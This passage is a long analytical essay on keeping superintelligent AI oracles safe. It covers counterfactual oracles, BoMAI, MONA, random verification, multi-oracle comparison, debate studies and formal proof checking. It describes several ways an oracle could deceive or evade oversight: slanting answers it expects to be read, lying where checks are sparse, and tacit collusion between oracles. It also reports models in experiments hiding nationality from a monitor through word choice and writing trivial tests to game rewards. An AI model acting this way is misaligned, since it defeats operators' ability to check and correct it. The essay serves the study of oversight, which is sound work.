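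The same reasoning applies to a message that would persuade someone to release the oracle. By the time anyone reads the message, the oracle has already received a reward of zero and shut down. If the answer is erased, the message persuades nobody and scores poorly as a forecast. So an oracle that cares only about this reward has no reason to write the message.

The design depends on the erasure as well as on the scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a reward of 2F*o* − *o*² leads to the same best answer as the squared error, because the two differ only by F², which the oracle can't influence. But this is true only if nobody reads the answer. If people did read it, the oracle's reward in the company example would be 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², and its best answer would be the largest number it could announce.

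Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It predicted the profits of 26 companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the predictions. Published predictions affected profits by the same formula as before. The network learned only from erasure events.

The network's average squared error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones, because training had taught it to predict what would happen if nobody read its answers. A network that had learned this perfectly would underestimate each published profit by 30% of the profit the company would have made without a prediction. If the operators asked about every company equally often, its average squared error on published answers would be about 19. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the intended answers, but it doesn't test whether the design prevents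 manipulation, because a network this simple had no way to plan any.

### Which incentive disappears

Causal influence diagrams offer a way to check a design like this without knowing how intelligent the oracle is. They show events as points, with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the system's decision and its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proved that a system can benefit from controlling an event only if a path of arrows leads from that event to its reward. (Before applying the test, one removes the arrows for observations that don't help the system decide.)

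When an ordinary oracle predicts share prices or bankruptcies, its answer can affect the state of the world, which in turn affects its reward. The oracle therefore has both a means of influencing the world and a reason to do so.

The counterfactual oracle always lacks one of these arrows:

| Situation | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
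| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, nobody reads the answer | No | Yes |

In the last row, the oracle would still benefit if the world changed to match its answer, but it has no way to cause that change.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world, and people read the answer in only one of them. The reward depends only on the other copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning. Operators could then read every answer, but they would have to trust that the oracle planned with that imaginary world.

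### When it matters that people read the answer

The counterfactual oracle's prediction of 6 is correct for a world in which nobody reads it, so it may not hold for an investor who does. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* makes this objection, noting that people who ask a question know they will read the reply. The difference is irrelevant for questions about the weather, but it matters a great deal if an oracle tells a whole city that one bridge will be free of traffic. Drivers could then crowd onto a bridge that would have been clear if the oracle had told no one.

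For warnings, however, the counterfactual answer is the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people want predictions of danger so that they can prevent it. If a dam will fail unless someone repairs it, a counterfactual oracle predicts failure, and the engineers who read the prediction can repair the dam. An oracle that wanted its published warning to come true might instead word it so dully that nobody acted.

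Operators could try to correct for the effect of publication themselves. If they know the formula in the company example, they can work out that publishing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. But if they publish 7.8 instead, the profit becomes 8.88, and further corrections bring them toward 10.5, the ordinary oracle's answer. In the bank example, the result depends on where they start. If the chance of a run without any forecast were 30%, repeated corrections would lower it to 10%, but if it were 70%, they would raise it to 90%.

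*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that the oracle report a range of values determined by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the value that repeated corrections converge on. The company's range would be 6 to 10.5. The bank's would be 10% to 30% or 70% to 90%, depending on the starting point. The oracle could not choose a bank run on the grounds that it is easier to predict.

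A range is less informative than a number, and working it out requires estimating how people would react to answers they never see. Only the published answer can be checked against what happens. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if several predictions would come true, a separate program should choose between them using written rules that people can inspect. One possible rule is to prefer the prediction with the lowest estimated risk of harm, which for the bank would presumably be 10%. This lets people decide what the choice should depend on, though the estimates of harm still come from the predictor.

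### Grading an answer that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers a machine can grade against a source of information chosen in advance. A proposal for a fairer tax system has no correct value to compare it with, and a forecast for 2060 can't earn a reward until 2060. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle predicts whether a medical treatment will work. If its answer is erased, someone still has to test the treatment so that the oracle can get its reward. The hospital must then pay for some trials without seeing the prediction, including trials of treatments that the oracle expected to fail.

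This oracle's answers can be long, unlike the low-bandwidth oracle's. Operators can ask for a thousand numbers at once and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability, using a rule that rewards the oracle for getting both right.

The grading system has to be secure. If the oracle could write something that corrupted the grading program, it could earn a perfect score without predicting anything. Restricting answers to plain numbers would make this harder. People also must not read the erased answers. If an engineer looked at an erased forecast out of curiosity and then sold her shares, the answer would again be affecting the world.

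A second oracle can undo the design even if nobody breaks in. Suppose the first oracle's prediction is erased, and the operators ask a copy the same question and publish its reply. The first oracle can foresee this, so it no longer predicts what happens when nobody receives a prediction. If it expects the copy to answer 6, its own best answer is 7.8. But the copy can reason in the same way. If the operators keep asking until an answer is not erased, 10.5 is the only answer that identical oracles can all give and get right. The operators must therefore do without an answer to that question after an erasure.

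### When a system doesn't want what training rewarded

All of this assumes that the oracle wants its reward and nothing else. A trained system might have picked up other preferences, as earlier examples showed, and a well-designed reward wouldn't necessarily remove them.

Suppose an oracle wants high scores for accuracy but also wants more computing power. Every answer that people read scores zero, so if the oracle knew that people would read a particular answer, it could slant that answer to get more computing power without lowering its score. The oracle must therefore be unable to predict which answers will be erased, and the safest time to decide whether to erase an answer is after the oracle has finished writing it.

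Even then, rare erasures are a weak deterrent. With an erasure probability of 1%, a slanted answer loses accuracy points only once in 100 times and can influence readers the other 99. If slanting an answer loses the oracle 10 points when the answer is graded and is worth 1 point to it when people read the answer, the expected loss is 0.1 points and the expected gain is 0.99. With an erasure probability of 95%, the expected loss would be 9.5 points and the expected gain 0.05, but the operators would lose almost all their answers. The design therefore removes the motive that comes from the reward, but gives little protection against motives from other sources.

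### Rewards that end before the answer leaves the room

Many tasks people would like to give an oracle, such as constructing a good argument, need a human judge. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a system that a person can reward without giving it a reason to influence the outside world. They called it BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". "Myopic" means it tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode, a single session with a time limit.

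BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. By the time its answers can affect anything outside, it can no longer gain or lose any reward from that episode, so taking over the world the following week would not increase that reward.

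However, BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could learn something false. It might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that an operator it had tricked could later start a process outside the room that changed this number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience can't rule out this theory.

Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which the outside world affects the rewards needs more memory, because it has to keep track of that world as well as the room. They proved that, if the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will very probably settle on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also proved that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses some of its actions early on.

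The proof of safety assumes that the dangerous theories need more memory. As initial evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments. The proofs also assume that the true theory of the world is among those BoMAI considers. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the whole world many times over, which makes it impossible to build. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no stated limit on how many episodes the operators must survive first. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't ensure good behaviour, since an agent acts on what it believes about the world.

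BoMAI still has an incentive to deceive the operator in the room, because a convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover the mistake and adjust the system. That is reasonable for a flawed mathematical proof, but less reassuring if the operator leaves the room with a plausible plan whose effects people can't reverse. BoMAI would have no incentive to cause the resulting harm, but it would also have had none to avoid it.

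### MONA and rewards for one step at a time

Google DeepMind has tested a related idea on language models in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which addresses plans that a system carries out over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that follow it. Suppose an oracle advises a ministry on ten questions, and flattering the minister in its first answer makes her rate the tenth more highly. Ordinary training would reinforce the flattery.

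MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each step credit only for its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later, made without seeing its results. The system can therefore learn to take steps that are useful later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worth taking. In a causal diagram, a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current step.

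In one experiment, versions of Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. Each version first had to rewrite the application without the applicant's nationality, and another model penalised any mention of it. The Gemini version then had to accept or reject the applicant using only its own rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

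With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its choice of words. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone to reject the English applicant. The monitor rarely flagged this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

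In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA improved the results in both experiments without anyone having to detect the cheating.

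The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed the summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on that copy's decision. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the copy. Approval from more skilled judges could cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market bet on how well each summary would work, they might notice the hidden signal, expect a high score and so reward the cheating.

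MONA can't prevent manipulation that succeeds in a single answer, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also requires the overseer to recognise a good idea before seeing it work. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a mistake, and a system trained with MONA would probably not learn moves like that. An oracle trained with MONA might therefore be unable to give some of its most valuable answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They also point out that it removes an incentive from training but can't guarantee what goals the trained system will have.

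*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is imperfect. It used a simple game from the original research, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath first confirmed from the published data that agents cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval used in that version of MONA with approval from a trained model, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task.

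Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original research, so they may have avoided cheating only because they had learned so little. It remains unknown whether an agent trained for longer would learn the task or learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

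## Checking the answers

Operators who can't be sure of an oracle's goals can still check its answers. But they consult a superintelligence because working out the answers themselves would take too long, so they usually have time to check only a few.

### Random verification

Random verification tries to make a few checks protect many answers. It has three rules:

1. The operators ask only questions that people could in principle answer without the oracle, given enough time and money.
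2. They collect all the answers before a random device chooses which ones to verify.
3. If any of the chosen answers is false, they reject the whole batch.

An oracle that knew which answers people would check could tell the truth in those and lie in the rest, so the operators have to choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them all. They also have to leave out questions whose answers people could never check, because the oracle could lie about those without being caught. If the operators reject the whole batch when they find a lie, the oracle has more to lose by lying, because its other answers can't influence anyone either.

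If a share *e* of the answers is false and the operators check *n* of them, the chance that they find no errors is about (1 − *e*)^*n*. If 0.3% of the answers were false, operators who checked 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). So if they check 1,000 and find none, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. A batch of 100,000 answers could still contain almost 300 false ones.

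| False answers in a batch of 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

The method works well against a careless oracle, which makes many mistakes, but badly against one that pursues a particular outcome and may need only one lie, perhaps about whether a vaccine is safe. The operators would have to check 95,000 of the answers in this batch to have a 95% chance of catching a single false one.

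Users can improve their chances of catching manipulation by checking the most important answers more often. If 20 answers would each commit the government to spending over a billion pounds, users could check all 20 and a random sample of the others. This helps only if users can tell which answers are important, and a superintelligence might see consequences that they miss.

The rule about rejecting everything is also hard to keep. If human checkers get one answer in 100 wrong, 1,000 checks of a perfectly truthful oracle will produce about ten apparent errors. Someone has to decide whether each mistake was the oracle's or the checker's, and operators who have waited a year for the batch will be tempted to blame the checkers. Checking is also slow. If each check takes a team a week, 1,000 checks will take one team about 19 years. An answer made up of true but selective statements would still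 pass.

Even so, people need some checks to learn how far to trust an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions on topics like physics and probability with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, chatbots that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for chatbots that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

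Those participants saw the truth after every answer. An operator who sees only one answer in 100 checked has much less to learn from, and if the oracle rarely lies, she would see a long record of correct answers.

### Asking several oracles

Operators could also put the same question to several oracles in separate boxes and compare their answers. If an oracle is rewarded only when its answer matches the others', it has to guess what they will say. The truth is a natural guess, because each oracle can work it out alone, while there are countless possible lies.

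Putting oracles in separate boxes doesn't ensure that their answers are independent, because they may still be able to coordinate. An answer that people settle on without communicating is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. The paper also reports tests of more than 20 language models on games like this, in which the models often coordinated at least as well as people. The models did worse when the obvious choice depended on culture, and those from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

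Oracles that try to match each other's answers may also settle on something other than the truth. Suppose a minister has said for years that a new harbour should be in the north, and she asks three oracles where to build it. Each can work out the best site, but each can also guess that the others will say "the north" to please her. If the evidence is so evenly balanced that honest oracles might disagree, an oracle is more likely to match the others by saying "the north". The operators can leave her opinion out of the question, though an oracle might infer it from the choice of sites. Oracles trained in the same way may also share a preference. If all three want more computing power, each could expect the others to lie to get it, and tell the same lie.

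The operators then need a rule for disagreements. If they discard every disputed answer, one lying oracle can block any answer it dislikes. Suppose the health ministry asks four oracles whether hiring nurses would shorten waiting times and whether a computing centre would. Both would help, but nurses would help much more. A lying oracle that wants the computing centre can dispute the answer about nurses and agree with the one about the computing centre. The ministry then discards the answer about nurses and is left with only the one that favours the computing centre.

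Following the majority stops a single lying oracle from blocking an answer, but it lets three liars out of five decide every answer. Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to check. The ministry could investigate the disputed question about nurses itself, and so spend its limited time on a question that at least one oracle must have answered wrongly.

This works only if errors lead to disagreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied "false agreement", in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

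*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two oracles each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 4.2%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues paired models from the same family and from different families, using a method that reads a model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, errors were less correlated when the models came from different families, but mixing families barely reduced false agreement, from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another version of the method, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as well as the similarity between them, and a more different partner may also be less accurate.

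Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so comparing the answers of superintelligent models may be a weaker check.

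These models agreed on falsehoods because they made similar mistakes, not because they were trying to mislead anyone. Oracles that wanted to deceive their operators in the same way could presumably agree on falsehoods more often.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that operators can use without knowing the correct answer. The operators ask separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models answer "yes" to both questions, they share an error. But the check misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other, such as "yes" to "larger" and "no" to "smaller", and a competent liar would keep its answers consistent.

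### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can benefit from the advice of a cleverer adviser that may be hostile, because computers already play far better than people and each game has a clear result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of chess oracle. A friendly oracle wants the player to win, and an "anti-aligned" one wants the player to lose. The player gets one at random and knows the odds but not which kind it is. The odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it.

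The oracles would learn the way AlphaZero did, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. The player would also be a program at first, so that training could include millions of games. People could replace it later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch to a suggested move. This would show whether the advice had made a difference.

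The main result would be how likely the oracle has to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for users of a superintelligent oracle than a threshold of 20%. Researchers could also learn whether it helps to ask questions, or to follow only advice that one understands.

Miller and colleagues point out that a low threshold for trusting an oracle can be misleading. Suppose a prize lies behind one of 50 doors and only the oracle knows which. A player who guesses has a 2% chance of winning, and so does better by following an oracle that has just a 3% chance of being friendly. The threshold is low because the player has little to lose, not because the player can detect lies. A government that follows bad advice about its economy has much more to lose.

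The friendly oracle also has a difficult task, because the best move sometimes looks absurd to a human and a hostile oracle can copy anything a friendly one says. It may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that looks good. If the same is true outside chess, suspicious operators would lose some of an honest oracle's most valuable advice.

*Deception Chess* describes a version with human advisers, which a forum user called Zane organised in 2023. A weak player called Alex played against a computer of intermediate strength while three stronger players advised him in a group chat. Of the advisers, Zane was honest, and Adam and Aphyer wanted Alex to lose. The game took about two and a half hours.

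Alex won. He judged the moves rather than the advisers, avoided risky positions, and took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed. He said he could recognise good moves he wouldn't have thought of himself. But he failed to identify the honest adviser, and at the end thought it 70% likely to be Aphyer.

Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted it and then betray him, but never got the chance because the computer played so badly. At one point, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move, and Aphyer made up a worry that the queen would get trapped. Alex played safe. Later analysis showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had kept Alex from following bad advice.

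The second game, unlike the first, ended in a loss for the player. He was new to chess, so the skill gap between him and his three advisers was wider than in the first game. Short of time and confused by chess notation, he captured a rook on one liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying.

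Zane never organised a third game. One win and one loss can't show how well people handle dishonest advisers, and the players differed in much more than the size of the skill gap. The games do show that finding the liar and making a good decision are separate problems. Alex made good decisions without finding the liar, while the beginner suspected the right person and still lost.

### Larger studies of conflicting advice

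*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared one AI adviser with two that argued against each other. In the study, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from one model. The single adviser was especially harmful when it argued against someone who had started with the right answer, and only 49% of those sessions ended with the person still right.

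Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar in experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Debates raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Groups did best when they voted after reading a debate, with confident members' votes weighted more heavily, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy further, so a committee of operators might do better to vote without one.

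Operators may not be able to rely on a weaker AI that they trust more than the oracles to do the judging. Debates didn't reliably help the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Conflicting advice therefore seems to help people, but a group that is right 65% of the time still gets about a third of the questions wrong. These experiments also guaranteed that one of the two advisers would argue for the truth as well as it could. Operators can assign each oracle a side in a debate, but they can't force it to argue well. If both oracles prefer the false answer, the one defending the truth can argue badly on purpose.

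### Proofs that need no trust

People can sometimes check a mathematical answer completely without trusting whoever supplied it. Sarma and Hay wanted to connect computer algebra systems to theorem provers, which check that each step of a proof follows from fixed axioms. A mathematical oracle's answers would then come with proofs that a separate program could check. Writing such proofs was slow in 2017 and, they noted, often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, so engineers mainly used theorem provers for critical software and computer chips.

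AI has since taken over much of that work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a widely used proof checker, and verify it. The agents also settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI published a Lean proof of that too. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI on the mathematics.

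Nobody has to know what the agents wanted, either, because the proof would be just as valid if they had secretly preferred more computing power. Random verification leaves most answers unchecked, but Lean checks every step of a proof and rejects invalid steps however persuasive the agents are.

The checker itself can have faults, and an oracle might find one. In July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. The Lean developers, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explained that the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. They released a fix within an hour of receiving a report. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug would have let someone prove any statement,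 including a false one.

A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug. Comparing checkers is more promising than comparing oracles, because checkers are fairly simple programs with no preferences. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could get past both checkers by exploiting the bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda, which its developers have also fixed.

### What people still have to check

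A valid proof may prove the wrong thing. Suppose engineers ask an oracle for a program to control the traffic lights at a crossroads, with a proof that it never shows green in two crossing directions at once. A program that keeps every light red meets this requirement, because the engineers didn't also ask for a proof that traffic can get through.

This happens often when an AI writes the formal statement as well as the proof. In *From 67% to 97%* (2026), igorrivin describes testing the theorem prover Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced verified proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problems in the book. Statements that people rely on can be faulty too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* examined five widely used sets of test problems for Lean and confirmed 398 defects by computer. Some theorems were false,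 and others were true only because their assumptions could never hold.

One safeguard is for people to write the formal statement before the AI starts work. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files" that fix the target this way, but warns that the target may be wrong. Another safeguard is to ask other AI systems whether the statement matches the original question. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires two models from different developers to agree that it does, which again creates a risk of false agreement.

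People can do this part themselves if the statement is short. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes only a line to state although its proof runs to hundreds of pages. But even a short statement needs careful reading. The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI's system proved the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who heard only that the equations "break down" could easily think the system had proved this for a fluid with no outside force.

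A proof checker also doesn't control which questions people ask. For example, OpenAI chose to work on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. If operators let an oracle suggest what to prove next, it could steer their research even if all its proofs were valid.

### Why advice about society has no equivalent

Suppose a city asks an oracle whether to cap rents and demands a proof, perhaps that average rents will be lower in five years with the cap than without it. The proof would need assumptions about what landlords, builders and tenants will do, which can't be derived from the axioms of mathematics. The proof checker Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. An oracle that wanted a particular decision could therefore slant the assumptions and still give a valid proof.

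The city also has to decide what it wants. A cap might lower rents for current tenants and leave fewer homes for people who move there later. A proof could show how large each effect is under given assumptions, but residents would still disagree about which matters more.

Miranda is more optimistic, and sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and relationships couldn't be expressed in a formal language. People would then only have to check that the question was right. He accepts that we may not be able to delegate working out what we want. Even if he is right, the method saves work only when the statement is much shorter than the proof. Armstrong observed that a full account of a political movement's values would be very long, and people couldn't check it at a glance, just as they couldn't check the oracle's reasoning.

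Some parts of political advice can still be proved, such as whether a budget adds up or whether a voting system can ever produce a tie. For the rest, the city would have to rely on evidence and trials, and it would often see only what happened under the policy it chose. If it adopts the rent cap, nobody will observe what rents would have been without it.
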